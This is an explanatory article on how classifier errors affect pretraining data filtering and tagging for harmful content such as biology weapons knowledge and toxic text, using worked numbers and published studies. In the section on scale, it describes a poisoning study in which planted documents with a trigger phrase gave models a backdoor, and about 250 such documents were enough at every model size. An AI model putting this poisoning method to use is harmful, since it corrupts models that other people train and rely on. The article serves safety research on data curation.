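# How classifier errors act under pretraining filtering and under tagging

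## Filtering, tagging and the four outcomes of a classifier

Developers of a language model can use filtering or tagging to limit the influence of some kind of text, such as insults or virology papers, on the finished model. Both methods start with a classifier, a program that picks out the unwanted text from a collection too large for people to read. Filtering deletes the text that the classifier picks out, while tagging keeps it and labels it so that the model can learn to tell it apart from the rest. Classifiers make mistakes, and the effect of a mistake depends on the method. A harmless document picked out by accident is deleted under filtering but stays in the collection with the wrong label under tagging.

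The text in question is the corpus used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it learns, start at random values. The model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. The aim is to reduce the loss, which is the average penalty for poor predictions. Even research projects use very large amounts of text. For *Deep Ignorance*, an experiment on removing biology text, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 410 million web documents, or 500 billion tokens, and then on another 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. The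 training procedure does not distinguish text that the developers would like the model to imitate from text that they would not.

### From scores to flags

A classifier gives each piece of text a score, and the developers choose a threshold. The classifier flags text that scores above the threshold and passes the rest.

Many kinds of classifier can produce the score. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used an existing toxic-comment detector to estimate the probability that a reader would find each sentence rude or disrespectful. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) graded web text from 0 (safe for everyone, including children) to 5 (hate speech, threats, instructions for crimes). It ran two classifiers over each text and kept the higher grade.

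O'Brien and colleagues first screened documents with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on biology with possible weapons uses. One version of their pipeline removed every document that contained two or more of the terms. Another version ran a small neural classifier on those documents and removed only the ones to which it gave more than a 1.05% probability of being unwanted.

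Developers often choose a threshold like that for how much text it removes more than for the score itself. The 0.0105 threshold removed about 5% of the material in the second training phase. When Rathi and Radford (2026) compared classifiers of medical text in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they set each one's threshold so that it flagged exactly 20% of tokens. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ranked documents by medical content and removed them from the top down until they had taken out 20% of the corpus's tokens.

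### The four outcomes

Target content is text that truly belongs to the unwanted kind, and benign content is all other text. The classifier either flags or passes each document, so there are four possible outcomes. A correct flag is target content that the classifier flags. A missed document, or false negative, is target content that it passes. A false alarm, or false positive, is benign content that it flags, and a correct pass is benign content that it passes.

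This running example uses made-up but plausible numbers. A corpus holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 (1%) are target content and 990,000 are benign. The classifier correctly flags 9,500 target documents (95%) and misses 500. It wrongly flags 49,500 benign documents (5%) and passes the other 940,500.

Four measures describe the situation:

- The base rate, *b*, is the share of the whole corpus that is target content, here 1%.
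- Recall, *r*, is the share of target content that the classifier flags: 9,500 / 10,000 = 95%.
- The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of benign content that it flags: 49,500 / 990,000 = 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged text that is truly target content: 9,500 / 59,000, or about 16%.

The last figure surprises people who meet it for the first time, since a classifier that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text sounds like a good one. But precision depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier:

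precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Benign documents outnumber target documents 99 to 1 in this corpus, so 5% of the benign documents is many more documents than 95% of the target documents. If the base rate were 10%, the same classifier would have a precision of about 68%.

The threshold also links recall and the false alarm rate. Lowering it makes the classifier flag more text of both kinds, so both rates rise, though one may stay the same. Raising it has the opposite effect. A better classifier can improve one rate without harming the other, but moving the threshold usually cannot.

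Published figures for these measures depend on the test documents. O'Brien and colleagues report that their keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% on a test set that mixed scientific papers with web documents. Those two figures, together with the reported accuracy of 55%, imply that target content made up a little over a third of the test set and that the list flagged roughly 69% of the benign documents in it. The same list flagged only 8.42% of the documents in the pretraining corpus, so its false alarm rate there must have been somewhere near 8% or below. The rates differ because most of the web contains no virology, while the benign part of the test set consisted largely of hard cases, among them general biology papers and web documents that the researchers had collected because the list had flagged them. The 44% precision on the test set is therefore a poor guide to precision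 on the corpus.

In practice, recall measures agreement with reference labels, since nobody reads a million documents to determine their true classes. Maini and colleagues measured 95% recall for their paired classifiers, counting any grade of 1 or more as unsafe, but the reference grades came from GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model. O'Brien and colleagues relied partly on papers sorted by biosecurity experts and partly on another language model's judgments. If the reference labels contain the same mistake as the classifier, that mistake does not show up in the measured recall.

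Finally, *r* and *f* are averages, so they do not show which documents the classifier gets wrong. Its errors may be random within a class, so that the missed documents resemble the flagged target documents, or systematic, recurring on the same kinds of text. The keyword list makes systematic errors. Its terms include "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and "antimicrobial surfaces", so it flags a harmless article that uses any two of them on every run. Language models used as classifiers make less predictable errors. While choosing a model for the job, Maini and colleagues found that one small model had falsely flagged a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens, grading it 3 out of 5 for "illegal activity".

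### What filtering does with a flag

Filtering removes the flagged text before pretraining. In the running example, the developers delete 59,000 documents and train the model on the remaining 941,000.

A filter does not have to score and remove text one document at a time. Korbak and colleagues scored sentences, averaged the scores over each document, and discarded documents whose average fell on the wrong side of the threshold. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens.

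Filtering doesn't usually shorten training, because researchers who want to compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one have to train both on the same number of tokens. They make up the difference with more of the text that passed the filter. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on slightly more than one full pass of the remaining text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects the conduct of models trained on it, describes a keyword filter that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and replaced the flagged documents with randomly chosen ones from the retained corpus. In the running example, the replacements would come from the 941,000 documents that passed, including those the classifier missed.

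### Two ways of placing a tag

Tagging leaves all 1,000,000 documents in the corpus and adds special tokens that never occur in ordinary text. A flag tag marks flagged text, and a clean tag marks the rest. Some designs leave unflagged text unmarked instead of using a clean tag.

Korbak and colleagues use two visible tags in a method they call conditional training. They split each document into sentences (or lines, for computer code), scored each one, and placed a "good" token before those that met a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. An insulting sentence in a polite article thus gets a "bad" token, and the next polite sentence gets a "good" one. During pretraining the model learns to predict the tags and the text together, so it learns what tends to follow each tag. To generate text, the researchers prompt the model with a "good" token so that it predicts the kind of text that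 followed that token in training. For ordinary prose they also set the probability of both tags to zero during generation, which keeps the model from switching to "bad" partway through.

The researchers left a random 1% of sentences untagged so that the model would still see some text without tags. They found that this slightly improved its general predictions and made its conduct only negligibly worse.

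Maini and colleagues used a single tag, a warning token for potentially unsafe content. They inserted copies of it only into flagged text, at random positions unrelated to where the offending words are. They set the number of copies at 5% of the text's length, having also tried 3% and 10%, so a flagged passage of 1,000 tokens would contain about 50 warnings.

This tag is also used differently at generation time. There is no "good" token to start from, so developers use the probability of the warning token instead. The model drafts several candidate continuations in parallel, and the procedure checks how probable the warning is as the next token of each. It discards the half of the candidates where the warning is most probable, then chooses among the rest as usual, by the probability the model assigns to the text. The tag thus works as a built-in detector that the model learns from the classifier's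 flags.

Applied to the running example, with the whole document as the unit for simplicity, the methods treat the four groups as follows.

| Group | Documents | Filtering | Tagging with "good" and "bad" | Tagging with one warning token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 9,500 | Removed | Kept, marked "bad" | Kept, with warnings |
| Missed documents | 500 | Kept | Kept, marked "good" | Kept, no mark |
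| False alarms | 49,500 | Removed | Kept, marked "bad" | Kept, with warnings |
| Correct passes | 940,500 | Kept | Kept, marked "good" | Kept, no mark |

### Two aims

Developers filter or tag pretraining data for different reasons, and a classifier error that defeats one purpose may have little effect on another. Two aims cover most of the published work.

One aim is knowledge absence, which means that the model's weights should not hold the target knowledge, even for someone who tries to extract or restore it. O'Brien and colleagues pursued this aim for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. They wanted these models to lack the biological knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. For safety, they worked with proxy knowledge, which is closely related to the dangerous kind but not dangerous itself. A refusal to answer would not have met their standard, because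 anyone with the weights can train the refusal away. They therefore tested their models with exam questions and also attacked them by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

The other aim is behavioural control, which means that the model should not produce target content in use, whatever it knows. Korbak and colleagues had this aim for toxic language. They cared about the text the model produced, not whether it had learned what an insult is, and they thought it better to keep the undesirable text in the training data. They drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same toxicity detector that had scored the training data. They also searched for prompts that would provoke an offensive reply.

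*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a design that takes the separation of knowledge and conduct further. A special token switches on a separate mode, and misaligned text (examples of conduct the developers do not want) appears in training only under that token. The aim is for the model to learn what the text contains but associate the bad conduct with the mode, which ordinary users never enter.

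Neither aim is by definition tied to one method. *Alignment Pretraining* used a keyword filter to delete text about AI and test how the model's behaviour would change. Korbak and colleagues compared filtering and tagging on the same toxic text.

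## Missed documents under filtering

The missed documents, 500 in the running example, remain in the filtered corpus with nothing to distinguish them from the benign documents that also passed. The model trains on them as ordinary text.

Each training step takes a batch of *B* documents and changes the weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ − (η / *B*) × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_B)

Here *g*ᵢ is the gradient of document *i*, the direction in weight space that raises the loss on that document fastest, and η is the small step size. Filtering removes the gradients of the documents it deletes, but a missed document's gradient is included with the same coefficient as that of any other document in the batch.

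A missed document may even produce a larger gradient in a filtered model than in an unfiltered one. At the model's output, the gradient on the correct next token's score has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. An unfiltered model that has read a lot of virology might give a technical term a probability of 90%, so the gradient has size 0.1. If a filtered model gives the same term 1%, the gradient has size 0.99.

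Filtering does make target content rarer. Its share of the remaining corpus is

*b*(1 − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

which in the example is 500 / 941,000, or about 0.053%, down from 1%. If the developers then top the corpus back up to 1,000,000 documents with random repeats, the model will read about 531 missed documents, counting the repeats.

Rarity also makes the missed documents hard to find. An auditor who reads 1,000 random documents from the filtered corpus has about a 41% chance of finding even one, and would have to read about 5,600 for a 95% chance. Rerunning the same classifier doesn't help, because it gives the missed documents the same low scores. The finished model is little help either, since its weights contain no list of the training documents.

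### Removing medicine from models of different sizes

The harm from missed text depends on how much a model can learn from it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford measured this for medicine, chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, with proportionally more text for larger models. They trained some models on all the text. For others, they deleted whole documents that a classifier had flagged as medical, or replaced individual flagged tokens with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict.

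They then measured each model's loss on medical research articles. Raw differences in loss are hard to interpret, so they converted them into a compute slowdown. If it takes compute *C* to train a filtered model to a given medical loss, and a smaller amount *C*′ to train an unfiltered model to the same loss, the slowdown is *C* / *C*′. A slowdown of 1 means the filter had no effect.

The slowdown grew steadily with model size, reaching about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal at 1.8 billion parameters. On two medical licensing and entrance exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

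When the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size. By this rough conversion, a 30-fold slowdown means the document-filtered model matches an unfiltered model with about 330 million weights, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means the token-filtered model matches one with about 22 million. The smallest model in the experiment had 61 million weights, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered models' trend line below the sizes tested, and it is probably less reliable than the 30.

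The gap between document filtering and token removal comes at least partly from missed text. The token classifier found only about 23% of documents free of medical tokens, but the document classifier flagged just 18% of documents, so many that passed contained some medical text. The models' answers are consistent with this. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model gave a wrong but related answer, listing other foodborne bacteria, while the token-removal model wrote about cell division.

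Filtering also works less well when it starts late. In a separate test on models of up to 521 million weights, Rathi and Radford began filtering out medical text only partway through training. Starting 40% of the way through made the filter about ten times less effective, and the clean text that followed did not undo what the models had already learned.

Some non-medical text also makes a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove any text that has this effect, but they trained their classifiers to recognise medical knowledge, which they note is only a proxy. Some influential passages may pass the filter because their connection to medicine is hard to see. Such a passage is a correct pass by the definitions used here, but it has the same effect as a missed document, and measuring recall would not reveal it.

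### What happens when the classifier gets worse

To find out how much classifier quality matters, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels from their best token classifier. They trained a series of models, again with up to 521 million weights, at each level of noise. Small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Further increases weakened it more, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

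Even the cleanest setting in this test was far from perfect. The best classifier agreed with the reference labels on 89% of tokens, so the error rate before any flipping was already 11%. If *q* is the probability of flipping a label, the resulting error rate is

(1 − 0.89)(1 − *q*) + 0.89*q* = 0.11 + 0.78*q*

so flipping one label in ten gives an error rate of about 19%. The experiment can't show what would happen at 5% or 1%. Some of the 11% may also come from the reference labels, which the researchers generated automatically from the internal activity of another language model and describe as noisy themselves.

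The flips turned flagged medical tokens into missed ones and benign tokens into false alarms, so the test does not isolate the damage from either error. Missed text probably caused most of the damage, because removing benign tokens does not teach the model medicine.

The running example shows why the first flips would matter most. Flipping 1% of the labels moves 95 flagged target documents into the missed group and 5 missed documents out of it. The missed group grows from 500 to 590, an increase of 18%. At a flip rate of 40%, the missed group contains about 4,100 target documents, and raising the rate to 41% adds another 90, an increase of only 2%.

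Random flips are artificial, but real classifier errors seem to have an effect in the same direction. When Rathi and Radford set each of their classifiers to remove the same amount of text, the more accurate ones made better filters. Test-set F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, so modest differences had a visible effect.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, isolated the effect of missed documents more cleanly. They had a language model translate an entire corpus of simple English children's stories into Spanish, and treated the English stories as the content to keep and the Spanish ones as the target content. Because they built the combined corpus themselves, they knew the true class of every story and could leave any share of the Spanish stories unflagged. They deleted the flagged stories and trained a model with 64 million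 weights on the rest.

The model's loss on Spanish was high when the filter missed no Spanish stories, but it dropped quickly when even a small share of them stayed in the training data. A filter with 99% recall was already clearly worse than a perfect one. The researchers adjusted each model's output probabilities before measuring the loss, so a model could not score badly on Spanish merely because it gave Spanish tokens almost no probability.

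Both results fit a simple calculation. Suppose loss on target text is proportional to *n*^(−β), where *n* is the number of target documents the model was trained on. With a made-up but plausible β of 0.1, the loss relative to an unfiltered model would be as follows.

| Recall | Share of target content missed | Loss on target text, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.07 |
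| 95% | 5% | 1.35 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.58 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.00 |

Each halving of the missed text raises the loss by about 7%. Going from 2% missed to 1% raises it by the same proportion as going from 100% to 50%, so most of the benefit comes from the last few percentage points of recall. The formula would give an infinite loss at zero missed documents, so the true curve must flatten somewhere before that point.

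The Spanish experiment probably makes the first few misses look worse than they would be in most real filtering. Spanish made up about 60% of the corpus, so missing 1% of it left roughly 7 million Spanish tokens, or 1.5% of the remaining training data. In the running example, missing 5% of the target content leaves it at 0.05% of the training data. Spanish children's stories also mostly repeat the same common words and grammar, whereas one missed virology paper may have little in common with the next.

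### Leakage and the recall grid

Shilov and colleagues also defined leakage, a measure of how much a model learns from each missed token. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, to get a curve of the loss on Spanish against the number of Spanish tokens. For a model trained by any other method, they could then look up how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Leakage is that number divided by the number of missed Spanish tokens the model was trained on. A model trained on 100 million missed tokens that did no better on Spanish than an ordinary model trained on 1 million would have a leakage of 0.01.

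Filtering has a leakage of exactly 1 by definition, because a filtered model trained on some missed Spanish is equivalent to an ordinary model trained on that much Spanish. The measure is useful because other methods can have a leakage below 1. Instead of filtering out the flagged Spanish, the researchers let it update only a small set of parameters, which they erased after training. With this method, leakage in the 64-million-weight model stayed under 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unflagged.

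Leakage counts tokens, and a model usually learns more from the first tokens on a subject than from later ones. A filter with 95% recall and a leakage of 1 can therefore leave more than 5% of the knowledge. In the table above, the 5% of text that gets through is enough to bring the loss down to 1.35 times the unfiltered level.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied recall and the false alarm rate together and compared filtering with their own method at each combination. Filtering matched their method at keeping Spanish out of the model only when recall was perfect. It did worse at almost all other combinations, with the largest gaps at recalls of 40% to 80%. Filtering usually gave the lower loss on English, however.

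The grid shows the difference between the two methods but not how much Spanish the filtered model knew at each point. The setup also penalizes false alarms heavily, because the researchers did not replace deleted English stories with other English text, so a model whose filter had many false alarms trained on less text overall. Still, the grid supports the view that recall is the main limit on what filtering can keep out, since a low false alarm rate did not make up for missed Spanish.

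In a second experiment with natural errors, Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to remove biology articles from English Wikipedia and trained models with 254 million weights. A filtered model had the same biology loss as an unfiltered model trained with 95% less compute, a slowdown of about 20-fold. A stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, where a good deal of biology presumably remained, raised the figure to 96%, or about 25-fold. The biology left in neighbouring subjects therefore made only a modest difference to the average loss here. The researchers warn against taking much comfort from this, because larger models learn more from each example and might learn a lot from the few that the filter misses.

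### The dispute over scale

Researchers disagree about whether missed documents become more or less dangerous as models grow. Larger models train on more text, so at a fixed recall they also train on more missed documents, and they learn more from each one. However, Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown from filtering increased with model size.

The main evidence for the pessimistic side comes from research on sabotage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in pretraining data. Each began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. In this case, the model would write gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

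They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights with 100, 250 or 500 such documents, scattered at random, and repeated each run three times. One hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

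Shilov and colleagues take this to mean that larger models need more accurate filters. The arithmetic behind the worry is simple. If *K* missed documents are enough to teach a model something, and the corpus holds *N* documents with base rate *b*, then the filter needs a recall above

1 − *K* / (*bN*)

With *K* = 250 and the running example's 10,000 target documents, the required recall is 97.5%. With the same base rate and the 410 million documents that O'Brien and colleagues used, it is about 99.994%. A classifier that still had 95% recall would miss around 205,000 target documents.

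However, Souly and colleagues did not test mislabelled natural text, and there are reasons to doubt that their number carries over to it. All 250 poisoned documents teach the model to associate the same trigger with the same very simple behaviour, and nothing in the corpus contradicts this because the trigger appears nowhere else. A few hundred missed biology papers may each cover something different, and knowing a field takes far more than one association. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a narrow set of backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more data.

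However, benign text can help a model a great deal in learning real knowledge, though it doesn't help with a nonsense trigger. A model trained on all of general biology needs less virology to make sense of a missed virology paper. Rathi and Radford give GPT-2 as a natural example. This early language model was trained on English documents with occasional French phrases, and researchers were able to get basic French out of it by prompting.

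The finding that more clean data does not dilute the effect of poisoned examples does seem to carry over to missed documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German. The effect depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had read, not their share of the data. Further training on clean text weakened this backdoor, but slowly. There is little reason to expect natural text to behave differently, so developers should not count on a larger benign corpus to offset a fixed set of missed documents. But they should not use the figure of 250 to estimate how many missed documents make a filter fail.

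The optimistic side relies on the growing slowdown, which is easy to misread. It compares a filtered model with an unfiltered model, and both improve with scale. Suppose that medical loss falls with compute as *C*^(−α) without a filter and as *C*^(−γ) with one. Rathi and Radford found the exponent to be smaller for filtered models, so γ is less than α. The slowdown then grows in proportion to

*C*^(1 − γ/α)

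But as long as γ is above zero, the filtered model's medical loss also falls with scale. A larger filtered model can therefore contain more medical knowledge than a smaller one, even if it is further behind its unfiltered counterpart.

Glarou and Jaggi repeated the medical setup with document filtering, and their results show how much depends on the measure. They compared the loss of filtered and unfiltered models of the same size on correct answers to medical questions.

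| Model size (million weights) | Extra loss on medical answers from document filtering |
|---|---|
| 113 | 1.39 |
| 224 | 1.24 |
| 521 | 1.37 |
| 1,030 | 1.27 |

The gap in loss stays roughly constant as models get larger. The compute slowdown can still grow, because a larger model needs more compute for each further reduction in loss, so the same gap corresponds to more compute. Filtering therefore gets more effective with scale when measured by compute slowdown, but not obviously when measured by the gap in loss.

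Rathi and Radford caution that their trend may reverse through "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective as models grow to some size and then less effective. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter missed, or from a handful of examples that a user or a search tool supplies in the prompt. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and they call for tests above 7 billion.

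The two sets of findings are compatible. Souly and colleagues found that a larger model needed about as many examples as a small one to learn the same thing. Rathi and Radford kept the filter roughly fixed and found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as model size increased. Their result is more relevant to broad knowledge of a field, though extending it to models many times larger is a guess. The poisoning result from Souly and colleagues is a closer match for a single procedure or fact that a few hundred documents describe, and an accurate filter could still let through enough text for a model to learn it.

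### Scattered misses and blind spots

That last case depends on which documents the classifier misses. Suppose the 10,000 target documents in the running example fall into 20 subtopics of 500 documents each, and the classifier misses 500 documents, for a recall of 95%. If the misses are random, about 25 documents remain on every subtopic. If they are systematic, the classifier might miss all 500 documents on one subtopic and catch everything on the other 19.

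Suppose a fact appears in 50 of the 500 documents on its subtopic. The model's chance of learning it depends on how many of those documents it is trained on.

| | Random misses | One subtopic missed completely |
|---|---|---|
| Documents left | About 25 on each of 20 subtopics | 500 on one subtopic, none on the others |
| Enough text for a fact that takes 1 document to learn | 92% chance, in every subtopic | Certain in one subtopic, impossible in the others |
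| Enough text for a fact that takes 10 documents to learn | Under 0.1% chance, in every subtopic | Certain in one subtopic, impossible in the others |

If a model needs to read a fact several times to learn it, random misses do little damage, but a blind spot lets the model learn a whole subtopic. If one reading is enough, random misses do more damage than a blind spot because they let the model learn most of the field. Larger models tend to need fewer examples, so random misses should become more of a concern as models grow. This calculation makes the simplifying assumptions that all documents are equally informative and that the subtopics are unrelated. Rathi and Radford's random flips are relevant only to the first column.

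A filter can miss whole kinds of documents because of its classifier or because of how the developers defined what to remove. A keyword list that requires two technical terms will let through a plain-language explanation that uses none. Rathi and Radford counted virology and immunology as medical, but not psychiatry, epidemiology or pregnancy. Those exclusions made sense for their exams, but developers who used the same definition to keep out knowledge of how diseases spread would leave much of it in the corpus.

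If a second classifier also has a recall of 95%, and its errors are independent of the first one's, it will catch 475 of 500 random misses. If it shares the first one's blind spot, it will catch none of the misses that the blind spot causes. But someone who notices the blind spot may be able to fix it by adding a few terms to a list, which would not work for random misses.

The problem is hard to notice because a broad test of the finished model can hide it. Suppose an exam has 100 four-choice questions, five of them on the subtopic the filter missed. A model that guesses on 95 questions and gets 90% on the other five will average about 28 correct answers. Pure guessing averages 25, with a typical spread of about 4 either way, so the model's score would probably look like guessing. Scores broken down by subtopic could reveal the problem if the exam has enough questions on each one.

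## Benign documents removed by mistake, and the price of higher recall

Developers who worry about missed documents can lower the classifier's threshold, but they pay for it in benign text. In the running example, the filter already deletes 49,500 benign documents to get rid of 9,500 target documents, or about five false alarms for every correct flag. The general formula for that ratio is

((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*f* / *r*)

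The part on the left depends only on how rare the target content is. It equals 99 at a base rate of 1% and 999 at 0.1%. At the lower base rate, the same classifier would delete about 53 benign documents for each target document. In the running example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%, with recall unchanged, for there to be as many correct flags as false alarms.

The ratio is a poor measure of damage because it depends on the base rate. The filter deletes a share *f* of the benign text whatever the base rate. If the target content were ten times rarer, precision would drop from 16% to about 2%, but the filter would still delete 5% of the benign documents. The effect on the model depends on the size of that share and which documents are in it.

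The share grows quickly at high recall. Suppose the classifier's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for benign and one for target content, far enough apart to give 95% recall with 5% false alarms. Moving the threshold then has these effects:

| Recall | Missed documents | False alarms | Share of benign text deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 22,100 | 2% |
| 95% | 500 | 49,500 | 5% |
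| 99% | 100 | 166,000 | 17% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 416,700 | 42% |

Raising recall from 90% to 95% removes about 55 more benign documents for each extra target document caught. Going from 95% to 99% removes about 290 more, and going from 99% to 99.9% removes about 2,800 more. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the last few points of recall, which do the most to keep knowledge out of a model, usually require removing the most benign documents per target document caught.

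### How the biology filter divides its errors

Shilov and colleagues cite the biology filter from *Deep Ignorance* as an example of the trade-off between precision and recall. They give figures of 44% precision at 98% recall, but these are for the keyword list alone, on a test set with a far higher proportion of target content than the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues measured 58% precision at the same recall on another test set, which contained only labelled papers and rewritten versions of them.

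Another filter in the same paper gives a better estimate of the keyword list's precision on the corpus itself. The neural classifier scored the documents that the list had flagged, and the filter removed only those with more than a 50% probability of being target content. It removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, against 8.42% for the list alone. If the neural classifier was roughly right, only about one in nine of the list's flags (11%) was correct, and the base rate was about 1%. This precision estimate is rough because the neural classifier also makes mistakes, but it is much closer to the 16% in the running example than to 44%.

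The low precision was partly deliberate, because the researchers preferred removing too much to missing target content. A term could stay on the list if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers were in target papers, so up to 60% could be in general biology papers.

In the two-stage version, the filter deletes a document only if the keyword list and the neural classifier both flag it. The combined rates are

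*r* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ and *f* = *f*₁ × *f*₂

where *r*₂ and *f*₂ are the neural classifier's rates on the documents that the list has already flagged. Adding the neural classifier can only reduce false alarms, and it can only add missed documents. The keyword list therefore needs very high recall, because nothing checks the documents it passes.

In the running example, suppose a second classifier reviews the 59,000 flagged documents and confirms 98% of the target documents and 20% of the false alarms. False alarms fall from 49,500 to 9,900, while missed documents rise from 500 to 690. Precision rises to 48%. The review also takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running their full two-stage filter took compute equal to 0.83% of that used to train the model.

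They tried the keyword list alone ("list") and the two-stage filter ("both") in each of the two training phases. The biology score in the table is the average score on two forms of an exam on knowledge related to biological weapons, where random guessing scores 25%. MMLU is an exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Biology score | MMLU |
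|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 44.9% |
| List | List | 29.9% | 43.2% |
| List | Both | 30.4% | 44.8% |
| Both | Both | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Both | List | 31.0% | 43.2% |

All four filters lowered the biology score by about the same amount. The MMLU score fell most when the list was used alone in the final phase, where academic text made up about 30% of the tokens and false positives were more likely to remove useful text. Using the list alone in the main phase did no visible harm. But these differences are small. The unfiltered model scores 45.7% on MMLU elsewhere in the paper, so a one-point gap may not be meaningful.

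### The neighbouring subjects

The keyword list removed nearly a tenth of the data but did little harm on most general tests, which surprised O'Brien and colleagues. They concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That may be right for general ability, but their four general benchmarks barely test biology, since three cover everyday reasoning and language and biology is a small part of the fourth. In the conference version of the paper, they report no apparent net loss specifically for abilities outside biology.

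False alarms tend to cluster in the subjects closest to the target. Suppose the running example's corpus contains 60,000 documents of general biology. The measured false alarm rate is 5% wherever the 49,500 false alarms fall, but their effect on biology depends on how they are distributed. The filter removes 5% of the biology documents if the false alarms are spread evenly over all benign text, and 82% if they all fall in biology. Under the made-up rule from the previous section, in which loss is proportional to *n*^(−0.1), the model's loss on biology rises by about 0.5% in the first case and about 19% in the second.

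The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues shows how much filtering can reduce a model's performance on neighbouring subjects. The table gives the slowdowns as percentage compute penalties. A penalty of 67% means that an unfiltered model could do as well with 67% less compute, which is a slowdown of about three-fold.

| Articles removed | Penalty on biology | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | Penalty on culture, geography and history |
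|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 96% | 67% | −15% |

Removing the three neighbouring subjects reduced knowledge of biology only slightly further and had a large downside. Because the researchers removed those subjects on purpose, the 67% figure is closer to the effect of a 100% false alarm rate in those subjects than to the effect of ordinary classifier errors.

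False alarms account for only part of the 7%. Biology articles also teach a model some medicine and chemistry, so removing them does some damage even if every flag is correct. Shilov and colleagues expect a perfect filter to do more of this damage, since it would also remove the biology that their filter missed.

The negative penalties mean that the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on culture, geography and history. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so other articles replaced the removed ones. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, so leaving it out made room for about 4% more of everything else, and the stricter filter added still more text on general subjects.

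A developer without spare text would not get this benefit. In the threshold table, the filter passes only about 57% of the corpus at 99.9% recall, so a training run of 1,000,000 documents would need about 1,740,000 raw documents. With fewer, the developer would have to repeat text or train for less time.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models trained with medical tokens filtered out did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology questions, but about as well on other sciences and on non-science subjects. Removing whole documents can also remove benign text, even when the documents are correctly flagged. Only about half of the tokens in the documents flagged by the medical document classifier were medical, according to the paper's token labels.

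### Filtering up to half of the tokens

To see how the trade-off changes with the threshold, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on data with between 3% and 50% of all tokens filtered out. They measured loss on medical papers and on papers in biology, the subject closest to medicine that they wanted to keep. Filtering more tokens raised the loss on both.

They then repeated the token-filtering part of the sweep on a series of models up to the same size, to test whether a harsh filter does less harm to larger models. This time they used loss masking, in which the model still reads the flagged tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. As the models grew, the harsher filters brought them closer to the desired combination of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text. At any given size, though, a harsher filter also worsened performance on the text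 they wanted to keep.

Rathi and Radford conclude that even a bad classifier can filter well if developers set its recall very high and can keep making the model larger. Such a filter removes nearly all of the target content and most, but not all, of the benign content. A large model can learn the benign subjects from what is left, but it has almost nothing from which to learn the target subject.

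High recall is a good trade when the classifier is good. In the threshold table, 58% of the benign text remains at 99.9% recall. Under the same made-up rule as before, loss on benign text rises by less than 6%, while loss on target text doubles from its unfiltered level.

A bad classifier has to delete much more benign text to reach high recall. One with 80% recall and 20% false alarms, again with bell-shaped scores, would have to delete about 92% of the benign text to reach 99.9% recall. The developers would then need more than twelve times as much raw text as they planned to train on, and loss on benign text would rise by nearly 30% if they trained only on what was left. Rathi and Radford ran this test with their best classifier and changed only its threshold, so they did not show that a poor classifier works.

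The argument also depends on large models needing less text to learn a subject, but this makes the documents the filter misses more useful to them as well. The argument therefore works only if the filter removes a much larger share of the target content than of the benign content. In the subjects nearest the target, the filter may remove almost everything.

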